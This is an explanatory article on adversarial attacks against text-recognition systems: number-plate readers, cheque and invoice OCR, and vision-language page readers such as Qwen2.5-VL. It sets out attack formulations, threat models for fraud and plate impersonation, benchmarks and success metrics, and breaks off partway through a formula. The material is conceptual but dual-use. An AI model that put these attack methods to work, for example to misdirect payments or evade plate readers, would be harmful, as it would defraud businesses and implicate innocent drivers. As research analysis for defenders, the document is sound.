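# Adversarial attacks on scene text recognition in number-plate reading and document extraction

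## How does a machine read text in an image, and what is an adversarial attack on it?

Scene text recognition (STR) converts the text in a photograph, such as one of a street sign or a number plate, into a string of characters. It is a branch of optical character recognition (OCR), which covers converting any image into text, including scanned pages. Businesses, banks and law enforcement use STR to extract information from documents and to recognise number plates, according to *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024). Road operators use plate readings to charge tolls, and *RoLMA*, a paper on attacking number-plate readers, also lists parking fees and traffic offences as uses. An adversarial attack on a text reader deliberately changes the image, or the object in front of the camera, so that the machine returns the wrong text while a person can still read it correctly.

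In an example from *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018), an OCR model reads a picture of a number plate as YRE-991. After Song and Shmatikov add a faint pattern of changes to the pixels, the model reads it as YPF-881. Four of the six characters are now wrong, and each resembles the one it replaced: R became P, E became F, and both 9s became 8s. The new string is just as plausible a plate, so the error doesn't look suspicious, and if a fine followed, it would go to the wrong car. The caption describes the victim as a plate recognition system, but Song and Shmatikov attack Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR engine, by altering an image file. The example therefore shows how a text reader can fail, but not whether a roadside camera would fail in the same way.

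### Finding text and reading it

Most text readers work in two steps. Detection finds the text in the picture and draws a box around it, then recognition converts the contents of the box into characters. A number-plate reader, for example, first finds the plate in a view of the road, then reads the six or seven characters on it. Tesseract similarly analyses a page's layout and cuts the text regions into single lines, then scales and normalises each line before passing it to its neural network.

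Much of the research on these attacks starts from already cropped images, so a successful attack shows only that the recogniser can misread an altered crop. The same attack could fail in a full system, where the detector may draw the box differently once the pixels change, or a scaling step may blur the changes away.

STR is harder than the older kind of OCR because fonts, lighting and camera angles vary in street photographs. OCR was mature on clean documents well before it worked on such images, as Baek, Kim and colleagues (2019) explain in *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?*. Traditional OCR programs cut a line into single characters, measured hand-picked features of each one (closed loops, line directions) and chose the nearest match. If the cut fell in the wrong place, the classifier was unlikely to identify the character correctly. Current systems skip the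 cutting and map a whole word or line to a string. An attacker therefore can't simply prepare one altered picture per letter and paste the letters together. Song and Shmatikov found that this does not work against Tesseract's neural network.

### The standard recogniser in four stages

Baek and colleagues compared a dozen published scene text recognition (STR) models and found that most fit one framework of four stages, with a few options at each stage.

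The transformation stage straightens the text in the image. Text on a curved sign, or on a plate seen from the side, is bent or tilted, and the later stages work better on a level line. A small neural network places a row of marker points along the upper edge of the text and another along the lower edge. A smooth warp (a thin-plate spline) then maps those points, and the pixels between them, onto a fixed rectangle. Some models omit this stage, but in those that include it, the marker positions depend on the pixels, so an attacker who alters the pixels can also alter the warp.

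Next, in feature extraction, a convolutional neural network slides small learned filters over the image and turns it into a row of columns. Each column holds numbers that describe one vertical slice of the text. Training favours features that help tell characters apart and suppresses information about font, colour and background. Tesseract produces one column for every three pixels of width.

A slice on its own is often ambiguous. Half an "m" looks much like an "n", and a thin vertical stroke could be an "l" or the edge of a wider character. The sequence modelling stage therefore adds context from neighbouring slices, usually with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the row in both directions and carries information from slice to slice. Rosetta, one of the models in the comparison, omits this stage to save computation.

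The last stage, prediction (also called decoding), turns the row of features into characters using either connectionist temporal classification (CTC) or attention.

Baek and colleagues combined two options for the warp that straightens the text, three for the feature network, two for the sequence model and two for the decoder, then trained and tested all 24 combinations on the same data. The best combination read 84.1% of the test words correctly, so in 2019 a strong model still misread about one word in six without any attack. It took 27.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 4.4 for CRNN, a simpler model from 2015 without the warp. Speed is one reason simple recognisers have stayed in use.

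### How CTC turns slices into text

CTC solves the problem of not knowing in advance which slices belong to which character. A wide "w" may cover five slices and an "i" only one. With CTC, the network gives each slice (also called a frame) one label, which is either a character or a "blank" that stands for no character. To produce the text, a fixed rule merges identical neighbouring labels, then deletes the blanks.

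Shao and colleagues give an example with ten frames. With a hyphen for the blank, the network's labels are

-ff-l-yy--

Merging the repeats gives -f-l-y-, and deleting the blanks gives "fly". Double letters are possible because merging happens before the blanks are deleted. To output "ball", the network must place a blank between the two l's, as in "bal-l", or they would merge into one.

Under this rule, an attacker who changes a frame's label does not always change the text. In the example, if altered pixels change the label of the fifth frame from l to r, the output becomes "fry". If they change it to a blank instead, the output is "fy". If they change the sixth frame from a blank to an a, the output is "flay". But if they change the fourth frame from a blank to f, the output is still "fly", because the extra f merges with the two before it.

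For each frame, the network outputs a probability for every character and for the blank. The probability of a label sequence is the product of its labels' probabilities in each frame. Many sequences can collapse to the same text, so the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that collapse to it. Training maximises the probability of the correct text by minimising its negative logarithm, the CTC loss. An attacker can compute the same loss for a wrong text and look for pixel changes that lower it.

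The simplest decoding method, greedy decoding, takes the most likely label in each frame and collapses the result. This can miss the most likely text. Suppose there are two frames, each with probability 0.6 for the blank and 0.4 for the letter a. Greedy decoding picks two blanks and returns an empty string, which has probability 0.36. The text "a" has probability 0.64, because three label sequences (aa, a- and -a, where - is the blank) collapse to it. Tesseract uses beam search, which follows a fixed number of promising sequences at once and adds up the probabilities of those that collapse to the same text.

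### Attention, transformers and whole-page readers

An attention decoder produces the text one character at a time. Before each character, it computes a weight for every slice of the image, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to average the slice features. For the first letter of a word, most of the weight is normally on the left. The decoder combines this average with the previous character and its internal state to produce the next character, and it stops when it produces an end marker. Because each character depends on the ones before it, the decoder learns some spelling patterns, such as which letters tend to follow "th". CTC learns less about spelling because it scores each frame's label separately once the features are fixed. But in an attention decoder, a wrong character also becomes part of the input for the next one and can cause further errors.

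*Vision Transformer for Fast and Efficient Scene Text Recognition* (2021) introduced ViTSTR, which replaces most of the pipeline with a single-stage model designed to be fast and use little computing power. ViTSTR cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. A transformer, a network that can combine information from all the patches, processes them together. ViTSTR then predicts all the characters in parallel, between a start marker and an end marker. ViTSTR and attention decoders have no collapsing rule, so changing any label before the end marker changes the text. With a CTC reader, some label changes leave the text the same, but this is little evidence of how hard it is to change a label in the first place.

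Encoder-decoder models use far more knowledge of language. An encoder turns the image into features, and a decoder generates text from them. The best-known example is *TrOCR* (Li et al., 2021), which combines a vision transformer as encoder with a language model as decoder, both extensively trained beforehand. One common version resizes the image of a text line to 384 × 384 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches, and the pre-training data contained 684 million lines of English text (*Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images*, 2022). The decoder outputs word pieces, which are fragments of a few letters, rather than single characters. TrOCR's three versions have 62, 334 and 558 million parameters (*Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, 2023), compared with about 8 million for CRNN.

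TrOCR reads one cropped line at a time, so it needs a detector to find the lines first. It also needs a lot of data, and its accuracy falls sharply without pre-training on synthetic text, as *Spanish TrOCR* (2024) reports. CTC models remain in use. The same paper treats CTC and transformer models as the two main approaches, and names EasyOCR and PaddleOCR as open-source packages that use a CTC recogniser by default. Researchers were still adapting TrOCR to new scripts in April 2026, when *Adapting TrOCR for Printed Tigrinya Text Recognition* (2026) extended it to Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia.

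A language model can also do the reading. Fujitake (2023), in *DTrOCR*, removed the separate encoder and used a single generative language model for recognition. Vision-language models generate text from an image and a text prompt, and some can read a whole page at once. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, trace the development of OCR models from CRNN through Donut and Nougat, two models that convert document pages without a separate OCR step, to general-purpose models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They attack DeepSeek-OCR, which represents a page of thousands of text tokens (words or parts of words) with a few hundred image tokens. This single model handles layout analysis, detection and recognition, and outputs formatted text with headings and tables in place.

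A page reader of this kind has learned a lot about what text usually looks like, so its mistakes are probably more fluent than a CTC model's and, at least in ordinary prose, harder for a person to catch. On a number plate or an invoice total, where one string of digits is as plausible as another, knowledge of language is much less help, both to the model in reading the text and to a person in spotting mistakes.

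### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err while a person still reads it correctly. It is hard to compute whether a person would still read the input correctly, so researchers usually set a numerical limit on the change and use that limit as a stand-in for human judgement.

The most common limit is on L∞ (read "L-infinity"), the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so an L∞ limit of 8 allows every pixel to become lighter or darker by up to 8, which a person will hardly notice on most photographs. This maximum is called the perturbation budget, written ε. An L0 limit instead restricts how many pixels change, but not by how much. On a word image 100 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, an L∞ budget of 8 lets an attacker adjust all 3,200 pixels slightly, which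 looks like faint grain if it is visible at all. An L0 limit of 30 lets the attacker turn 30 pixels from white to black, which looks like specks of dirt. Some studies use L2, the straight-line distance between the two images as lists of numbers, which penalises large changes more than small ones but forbids neither.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the machine reads any wrong text, while a targeted attack must make it read a specific text the attacker chose beforehand. A driver who only wants to avoid a toll may need only an untargeted attack, but someone who wants the bill sent to a particular other person needs a targeted one.

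In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how much the model's loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract this way, which was realistic because its trained weights are public. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output. Some systems return a confidence score with each answer, so the attacker can track how the score changes as the image changes. Others return only the text.

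A digital attack alters the image file after the camera or scanner has produced it. A physical attack alters the plate, the paper or the lighting before the image is captured, so the change has to survive printing, distance, angle and the camera's processing. This makes physical attacks much harder, although Song and Shmatikov did get Tesseract to misread one word that had been printed and rescanned.

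Most digital attacks amount to solving an optimisation problem. For a targeted attack under an L∞ limit, the form that Sun and colleagues use is, with slightly different letters:

minimise L( f(x′), t′ ) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and x′ is the altered image the attacker seeks. The text reader is f, so f(x′) is its output for the altered image, and t′ is the text the attacker wants it to output. The loss L is small when the output is close to t′ and large when it is far away. For a CTC reader with known weights, L can be the CTC loss, computed from the frame probabilities before decoding. ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and ε is the budget it must not exceed. A budget of 8 steps out of 255 is about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. The last condition keeps every pixel value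 in x′ between black and white, so that x′ is a valid image.

For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces t′ with the correct text t and maximises the loss instead. For a targeted attack, Yuan, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, require the wrong text t′ and search for the smallest change to the image that produces it. In one example, a CRNN reads an altered picture of the word IMPORTED as BUSINESS, though the picture looks nearly identical to the original.

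### Why a string is a different target from a label

Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which assign one label from a fixed list to the whole picture. An attack on a classifier can only replace that label with another. A text reader returns a sequence of any length, so an attack can also add or remove characters. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "coat", which becomes "coats" by insertion, "cost" by substitution and "cot" by deletion.

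This makes an untargeted attack easier in one respect, since a single wrong character is enough to spoil a number plate or an account number. It makes a targeted attack harder, because the output has to match the chosen text in length and in every position, and six characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits allow about 2.2 billion strings. The characters also depend on one another. Song and Shmatikov describe a change to the first two letters of "include" that makes the model output "exclude". The same change to the first two letters of "internally" may not yield "externally", because the recurrent layers mix information from the whole line into the features of each slice. An attacker therefore generally has to compute a new perturbation for each word and its surroundings.

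Success is also harder to define for an attack on a text reader than for one on an image classifier, whose answer is either right or wrong. A simple count of wrong characters would rate a comma dropped from a contract about the same as a changed price. Sun and colleagues point out that misclassification has no fixed definition when a reader returns only a string, so they had to choose a measure of string similarity and a threshold on it before they could say whether an attack had worked.

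## Who would gain from a misread text, and what access would they need?

A misread string is useful to an attacker only if software acts on it before anyone compares it with the image. Banks, document-processing firms, police forces and toll operators all let software do this to some extent, but the attacker's control over the image varies widely among them. The table covers outsiders, such as depositors, suppliers and drivers, but not employees or people who have broken into the computer system.

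| Setting | What a wrong string causes | Who controls the image before the model reads it | What the attacker can observe | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque deposit | The bank credits the wrong amount | The depositor, who holds the paper and often takes the photograph | Whether the deposit goes through | A second model reads the amount in words; some banks add image analysis, the issuer's own list of cheques or manual review |
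| Identity documents | A person passes under another name or number, or a search for the real one finds nothing | The applicant, if they upload the file | Usually only acceptance or refusal | Check digits on passports; an official record, if the firm consults one |
| Invoices and receipts | A firm pays the wrong amount or the wrong account | The supplier or employee who submits the file | Often nothing until the payment arrives | A purchase order or a person's approval, if the firm requires one |
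| Contracts and records | A false term or value enters a database, where searches and software agents rely on it | Whoever supplies the file | Often nothing, unless the attacker can use the same reader | A person who opens the original, perhaps much later |
| Police plate readers | An alert for the wrong car, no alert for the right one, or a false location record | The police or a contractor; the driver controls only the vehicle | Normally nothing | An officer must confirm a match before making an arrest |
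| Tolls and parking | The bill goes to another driver or to nobody | The operator; the driver controls only the vehicle | Whether a bill arrives | A person looks at the picture, if the operator requires it or someone disputes the bill |

### Cheques and identity documents

Cheque readers process the amount twice, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020). One model reads the figures and another reads the words, and the system flags the cheque if the readings differ or if either model has low confidence. To get $900 for a $100 cheque, an attacker must make one model return 900 and the other return "nine hundred". The attack has to be targeted, because a random error in one field will usually disagree with the other.

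Balkanski and colleagues fooled cheque-reading software that they had licensed from suppliers to major US banks. With their own copy, they could submit altered images and see each model's confidence scores for its most likely amounts. Someone who deposits a cheque by phone sees only whether the bank accepts it, and repeated failures with the same cheque would probably attract attention. A criminal would therefore need a copy of the software, or an alteration that was computed on another reader and also fools the bank's.

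The depositor holds the paper cheque but may not control the image file. People who steal cheques from the post prefer to deposit them at cash machines or remotely, according to FinCEN's *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud*, an analysis by the US Treasury's financial crime agency. With remote deposit, the customer sends the bank an image and nobody at the receiving bank handles the cheque, so there is one fewer person to notice odd specks of ink. If a banking app takes the photograph itself, the attacker has to tamper with the app or alter the cheque in ink, a physical attack that is harder to carry out than editing an image file.

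Criminals have simpler ways to profit from a cheque than fooling the software that reads it. FinCEN received 15,417 reports of cheque fraud linked to mail theft between late February and the end of August 2023, covering $688 million in actual and attempted transactions. In about 44% of the reports, thieves had altered the cheque, often after removing the ink with chemicals. Another 26% involved counterfeits made from a stolen cheque, and 20% involved a fraudulent signature. Thieves changed the payee's name more often than the amount. A perturbation that makes software misread only the amount is no use to someone whose name isn't on the cheque. It would better suit a legitimate payee who wants more money than the cheque is for. But that person's name is on the deposit, and anyone who looks at the image can see the true amount, so the payee would have to move the money before the payer checked.

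Official estimates of the growth in cheque fraud vary widely. In the Federal Register's *Request for Information on Potential Actions To Address Payments Fraud* (2025), three US bank regulators cite a Treasury estimate of a 385% rise since the COVID-19 pandemic, which would be nearly a fivefold increase. The Atlanta Fed's *Paper Chase* (2025), also citing the Treasury, puts the increase at nearly fourfold, while the Richmond Fed, citing FinCEN, reports that cheque fraud has more than doubled since 2020. Financial institutions filed 475,878 suspicious activity reports about cheques in 2025, 8.7% fewer than in 2024, according to Witchey's *What 2025 SAR Data Reveals About Fraud Across Payment Systems* (2026). These reports record suspicions and do not measure losses. Balkanski and colleagues cite losses of $1.3 billion, but that figure is for 2018.

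Americans write fewer cheques than they used to, but for larger sums. According to the Atlanta Fed, the average cheque rose from $1,772 in late 2018 to $2,830 in early 2025. An attacker who causes a misreading could therefore gain more today than when Balkanski and colleagues ran their tests.

Banks also have checks beyond the two amount readers. In a survey of about 400 US institutions in late 2025, Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) found that 63% had seen attempted cheque fraud. The measures respondents named against it included AI image analysis, manual review and Positive Pay, a service in which a firm gives its bank a list of the cheques it has issued. Positive Pay should stop a misread amount whatever caused the error, because the amount won't match the list, but it protects only customers who use it. Image analysis is less certain to work. The bank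 regulators note that products for detecting altered or forged cheques vary in effectiveness, partly because cheques have no explicit built-in security features.

With identity documents, it matters more whether the attacker needs a specific misreading. Someone whose name is on a watch list may need only an untargeted attack, since almost any other name will do, but someone impersonating a particular person needs the system to read that person's exact name and number. Passport check digits catch many random errors, but an attacker who chooses the whole string can include matching check digits.

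### Invoices, contracts and records

A supplier who emails an invoice controls every pixel in the file, so an attack on the image file is realistic in document processing but would be far-fetched for a driver. Sun and colleagues list contracts, invoices and identity documents as likely targets. They point out that OCR output goes into databases, retrieval systems and software agents, where a wrong transcription can affect financial or legal decisions.

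A dishonest supplier could simply type a larger amount on an invoice, so a perturbation helps only where a person and a machine read the same page and the machine's reading is the one acted on. Suppose a manager approves an invoice for $1,000, but the payment software has extracted $7,000. The manager's approval then covers a payment they never saw. If the manager approves the extracted figure instead, or the software compares it with a purchase order, the attacker gains little. Similarly, a lawyer may read the original of a contract correctly, but a colleague who searches the database a year later will find the false term.

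An untargeted attack can be enough to hide something. A garbled name or clause won't turn up in a search, and the attacker doesn't care what replaces it. Getting a firm to pay a particular bank account takes a targeted attack that gets every digit right.

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit images to the reader and see only the text it returns, with no confidence scores. Cost, delays and rate limits restrict the number of attempts. This fairly describes a paying customer of an online OCR service, but the supplier in the example has less information because they don't see what the recipient's software extracted. They would need to find out which reader the firm uses and test their changes on it elsewhere. For a commercial service, that could mean opening an account. For a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek-OCR, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and try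 as many changes as they like before sending a file. The recipient's system may compress or resize the page before reading it, so a change that worked in tests on the right model can still fail.

### Number plates

Police use of plate readers is widespread in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026) gives no official count of the cameras, but it cites an advocacy organisation's crowdsourced map, which showed over 137,000 at the end of August 2026 and attributed more than 80% of them to one company, Flock Safety. Every police department serving more than a million people reported using the technology, compared with nearly 22% of all departments. These figures appear to come from a 2020 survey, and the overall share may well be higher now. Software that reads plates through an existing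 camera can reportedly cost as little as $50 per camera, compared with $15,000 to $20,000 for a new device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024).

A plate reader compares each plate number it reads with "hot lists" of plates linked to stolen vehicles, wanted people and other vehicles of interest, and can alert an officer to a match in real time. It also stores the number with a time and place, so police can search for a car's past movements.

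Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, call an untargeted attack on a plate reader "disruption" and a targeted one "impersonation". Disruption is enough to escape a toll or a hot-list alert, while impersonation can send a bill or the police to someone else. Disruption can also harm another driver if the wrong string happens to be a real plate, but the attacker doesn't choose whose.

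The second check works much better against impersonation. The Congressional Research Service explains that a hot-list match alone does not give an officer probable cause for an arrest, and that the officer must first confirm that the information is accurate and up to date. An officer who looks at the plate should see that it differs from the one in the alert. Many systems also record the vehicle's type and colour, which may not match the vehicle registered to the impersonated plate. But if the attack suppresses an alert, the officer has nothing to confirm. The same is true of a wrong entry in the stored location data, which might go unexamined until an investigation depends on it.

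Ordinary misreads already cause trouble without an attacker. The Congressional Research Service describes cases where people claimed that a reader's error had brought the wrong vehicle or person under police scrutiny, though it does not name them. The same publication quotes one observer's 2019 estimate that plate readers were about 90% accurate, but cautions that the figure did not come from a formal study. Most misreads probably match nothing on a hot list and go unnoticed. Those that do match show how impersonation could harm an innocent driver if an officer trusted the alert without checking it against the plate.

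### Access to the model and access to the image

Many published attacks on plate readers require access that no driver would have. Kalidasu and Ganapathy compare six earlier attacks and classify three as needing "system-level" access, because they work only by digitally altering the captured image. They criticise a fourth because its design also assumed access to captured images, although its mud-like spots might in principle work on a real plate. Only the other two make their changes on or around a physical plate, one with light and one with a printed border.

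An intruder or corrupt employee with access to the captured images seems to have little reason to perturb them, since they may also be able to delete the record or type in another number. A perturbation would also leave behind a picture in which a person can still read the true plate. It might be useful to someone who can reach the images but not the database, which is a much narrower threat than a dishonest driver.

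An attacker can know how a plate reader's model works without having access to the images it processes. Kalidasu and Ganapathy assume that the attacker has the reader's weights and source code while preparing the attack, but no access to its software or hardware while driving past the camera. Although this is a white-box attack, it is easier for a driver to carry out than a black-box attack that edits the captured file. They chose an open-source reader, whose weights anyone can download. Commercial systems are harder to study, but their details can leak. The Congressional Research Service recounts that a 2019 cyberattack on a contractor that supplied plate readers to US Customs and Border Protection reportedly exposed hardware schematics and confidential agreements, but it does not list weights among the exposed items.

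### Attacks outside research

Official fraud figures offer little evidence on whether criminals use these attacks. The methods FinCEN lists range from forged signatures and washed ink to accounts in false names and help from insiders, but none involves misleading the reading software. The Federal Reserve Financial Services survey has no cheque-fraud category for such an attack either. A bank that found one would probably record it as an altered cheque, or as a processing error if nobody noticed the change to the image. A missed plate reading leaves even less to record. The lack of a category is therefore weak evidence that the attacks don't happen, though cheque thieves have little reason to try them when cruder methods succeed.

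### Text that its owner wants machines to misread

The same techniques can protect a text from copying. An owner who publishes pages as images can perturb the images so that people can read the words but OCR software can't extract them. The Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch, from 2023, is an example.

An owner who wants to stop others from extracting a document's text has full control of the file and needs only an untargeted attack, since any garbled output will do. The task is otherwise harder than fraud. The perturbation has to spoil much of the text, because a copied page with one wrong character is still usable, whereas one wrong digit can be enough to redirect a payment. The owner also doesn't know which text recognition system the copier will use and can't change an image that someone has already downloaded. The copier can resize the image, blur it slightly or try other systems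 until one works.

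## On which images are attacks tested, and how is success counted?

Researchers usually test an attack on a public set of images labelled with the correct text, so that others can repeat the test. Number plates are an exception, because a plate identifies a vehicle's owner. Kalidasu and Ganapathy photographed a car with an author's real plate and withheld the pictures for that reason. In *On the feasibility of attacking Thai LPR systems with adversarial examples*, Jiamsuchon, Suaboot and Rattanavipanon (2023) generated their plates with software instead.

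### The test images

The usual benchmarks for scene text are sets of cropped words. Shao and colleagues trained their models on 14.4 million computer-generated word images and evaluated them on IIIT5K, IC13, IC15, SVT, SVTP and CUTE80, six smaller sets that do not test detection.

IC15 images are hard to read because blur and uneven light are common. They were taken with Google Glass, a camera worn like spectacles, while the wearer moved about naturally. Shao and colleagues tried to prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.005 (about one step out of 255) could not alter a ViTSTR model's reading. They succeeded for 41% of the IC15 words they tried and 74.5% of the IC13 words. The same attack will therefore probably look stronger when tested on IC15 than on IC13.

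The name of a dataset doesn't always identify which images a study used. Shao and colleagues used the "born-digital" part of IC13, which consists of images made on a computer, while *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes IC13 as a set of natural scenes. The review also lists 250 test images for SVT because it counts whole photographs, while Shao and colleagues count 647 words.

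The plate sets are much smaller. Shrestha, Khakurel and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks*, photographed Nepalese plates at a government vehicle-testing centre and cut out the characters with a fixed mask. Their classifier identified 99.5% of the characters correctly before the attack and 25% after it, but they did not test it on finding plates or reading whole ones. Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested a complete plate reader, but on only one car.

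Document datasets differ mainly in what the system must return. FUNSD, CORD and SROIE test whether it can label or extract fields, DocVQA asks questions about a page, and OmniDocBench requires a transcription of the whole page. Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, used all of these except OmniDocBench. Some of their attacks change the characters and box positions that an OCR program has already produced, so those results measure how much harm bad OCR output causes, not how easily an attacker could cause bad output by altering an image. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, used DocVQA and OmniDocBench and altered only the page image.

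MNIST and EMNIST, two sets of handwritten characters, are convenient for trying out a method because the images are tiny and models train on them quickly. Using them reduces text reading to ordinary image classification.

| Set | Size of the test data | Content | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K | 3,000 words | Images from Google searches | Most curved or slanted text |
| IC13 (born-digital) | 1,439 words | Text in computer-made images | Blur, shadows and other camera effects |
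| IC15 | 2,077 words | Pictures from a camera worn on the head | Carefully framed pictures |
| SVT | 647 words | Google Street View, often noisy or blurred | Indoor text |
| SVTP | 645 words | Street View from an angle | Most front views |
| CUTE80 | 288 words | Natural scenes with much curved text | Enough images for fine comparisons |
| Nepalese characters | 1,057 characters, training images included | The ten digits and A, B and F | Whole plates and moving cars |
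| Thai plates | 100 plates | Generated images with two consonants and four digits | Photographs |
| Kalidasu and Ganapathy's photographs | 358 photographs | One car from many positions, in several kinds of light | Other plates and vehicles |
| FUNSD | 8,707 word boxes | Scanned forms | Phone photographs |
| CORD | 2,356 word boxes | Receipts | Long documents |
| SROIE | 40,411 word boxes | Scanned receipts | Phone photographs |
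| DocVQA | 1,285 pages with 5,349 questions (validation part) | Questions about document pages | Any text that no question concerns |
| OmniDocBench | 1,651 pages | Text, formulas, tables and reading order | Any extra weight for important fields, such as an amount due |
| MNIST | 10,000 characters | Handwritten digits | Neighbouring characters |
| EMNIST | Varies by version | Handwritten letters and digits | Neighbouring characters |

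No set in the table consists of cheques or identity documents. The small sets also give imprecise success rates. A 70% success rate measured on 100 plates has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, even if the plates are a fair sample of those on the road.

### How wrong is a wrong reading?

Suppose a plate reads 23FC6A and the model returns 28FC6A. Word accuracy is the share of images that the model reads entirely correctly, so this plate counts as 0. The edit distance is 1, because one substitution (8 for 3) turns the true text into the output. The character error rate divides the edit distance by the length of the true text, which gives 1/6, or about 17%.

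If an attack makes a plate reader misread 23FC6A as 28FC6A, it has succeeded as an untargeted attack. If the target was 28FC5A, it has failed, because it changed the 3 to an 8 but didn't change the 6 to a 5. A study that scored attacks by their similarity to the target would still give this one five characters out of six.

Word accuracy is a more useful measure than character accuracy for number plates, because character accuracy makes a plate reader seem better at reading whole plates than it is. If a plate reader gets 99.5% of characters right and its errors are independent, it reads about 97% of six-character plates correctly. At 90% of characters, it reads only 53% correctly.

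Document benchmarks often give partial credit for a nearly correct answer. DocVQA uses average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), where "Levenshtein" is another name for edit distance. For each answer, let d be the edit distance from the correct answer divided by the length of the longer string. The score is

1 − d if d < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If a question has several acceptable answers, the best match counts. ANLS is the average score over all the questions, so 1 is perfect.

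ANLS gives partial credit, which can hide the change an attacker wants. If the correct answer is $1,000 and the system returns $7,000, one character in six is wrong and the answer scores 0.83. An attack that changed only the first digit of every amount could do serious damage and leave ANLS fairly high. Exact match would count each of these answers as wrong, because it gives credit only for a completely correct answer.

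For whole pages, OmniDocBench also divides edit distance by length, but reports the distance itself, so 0 is perfect and higher scores are worse. Nguyen and Le score extracted fields with F1, which combines the share of returned fields that are correct with the share of true fields that the system found. F1 is low if either share is low.

### Why success rates cannot be ranked

Kalidasu and Ganapathy compare their printed border for number plates (the "rim") with earlier attacks. Their table lists success rates for disruption on image files of 97.3% for *RoLMA*, 95.6% for an earlier rim attack, 91.0% for Jiamsuchon and colleagues, 85.0% for another attack and 72.5% for their own. These rates don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that Kalidasu and Ganapathy's attack is the weakest.

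The 72.5% is the relative fall in correct reads. If a reader gets 80 of 100 photographs right without the rim and 22 right with it, correct reads have fallen by 58 out of 80, or 72.5%. The reader fails on 78 photographs with the rim, but it would have failed on 20 of those anyway. Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose this measure because their reader often failed to detect the plate even without the rim. They also report that, excluding images where the system detected no plate, the rim caused misreads in 46.6% of cases. The attack's success rate is therefore 72.5% or 46.6%, depending on the definition. The table's physical figures for the rim come from the most favourable light for each goal, which was full sun for disruption and dusk for impersonation.

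Jiamsuchon and colleagues used a stricter test than disruption. They counted an altered image as a success only if Tesseract returned a different, well-formed Thai plate number and a person could still read the original. Their success rate was 91% when they tried ten wrong plate numbers as targets for each image and let the user pick the result that looked most like the original. With only one target, it was 70%.

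Even success rates for hitting an exact target aren't always comparable, because some targets are harder to hit than others. Kalidasu and Ganapathy aimed at a plate number that differed from the true one in only two characters. An attacker who wants to send bills to a particular person has to hit that person's plate number, which may differ in more characters.

The budgets, or limits on how much an attack may change an image, are no easier to compare, because no formula converts one into another. Shao and colleagues consider changes of at most 0.01 to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues allow changes of up to 0.5, but only inside the strokes of a watermark that covers about 8% of the page. Shrestha and colleagues draw bars across a character, and each bar may be up to half as thick as the character is tall. The rim can have any colours but must stay outside the plate.

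An attack's success rate also rises with the number of iterations, or rounds of adjustment, it is allowed. Guo and colleagues define the rate as the share of images on which the attack fools the model within a given number of iterations. In a test on 200 DocVQA pages, Han and colleagues fooled the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on 53% of questions after 100 iterations and on 85% after 150.

Han and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly on the clean page, which excludes mistakes it was already making. A language model judges the answers. A wrong value, an irrelevant answer or no answer counts as a success, but a partly correct answer doesn't. For InternVL2.5, another vision-language model, they report a success rate of 72%. Altering the same pages lowered exact match from 85.4% to 18.3%, a relative fall of 79%, and ANLS from 0.917 to 0.308, a relative fall of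 66%.

Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies. Han and colleagues also tested an ordinary watermark with the same strokes in the same places as their optimised one. The ordinary watermark made InternVL2.5 fail on 8.9% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 72% for the optimised one. The pages, questions and scoring were identical, so the difference shows the effect of optimising the pixels.

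### How do researchers measure what a person would notice?

A success rate means little if the change also makes the text unreadable to people. Guo and colleagues list three usual measures for attacks on text recognition systems: the success rate, the average number of iterations and the average size of the perturbation, which stands in for how visible it is. None of these measures involves human viewers. The average size also covers only the images where the attack succeeded, so an attack that fails on every difficult image can appear subtler than one that succeeds on them with larger changes.

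Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) turns the average squared difference between two images, the mean squared error (MSE), into a score in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher score means a smaller difference. On the 100 × 32 word image from the earlier example of perturbation budgets, the faint grain scores about 30 decibels and the 30 black pixels about 20. The score is the same whether those 30 pixels are harmless specks in the margin or close the gaps in a 3. In the second case, a person will also see an 8 instead of a 3, so the attacker has simply changed the text.

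The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the matching window y in the altered image,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

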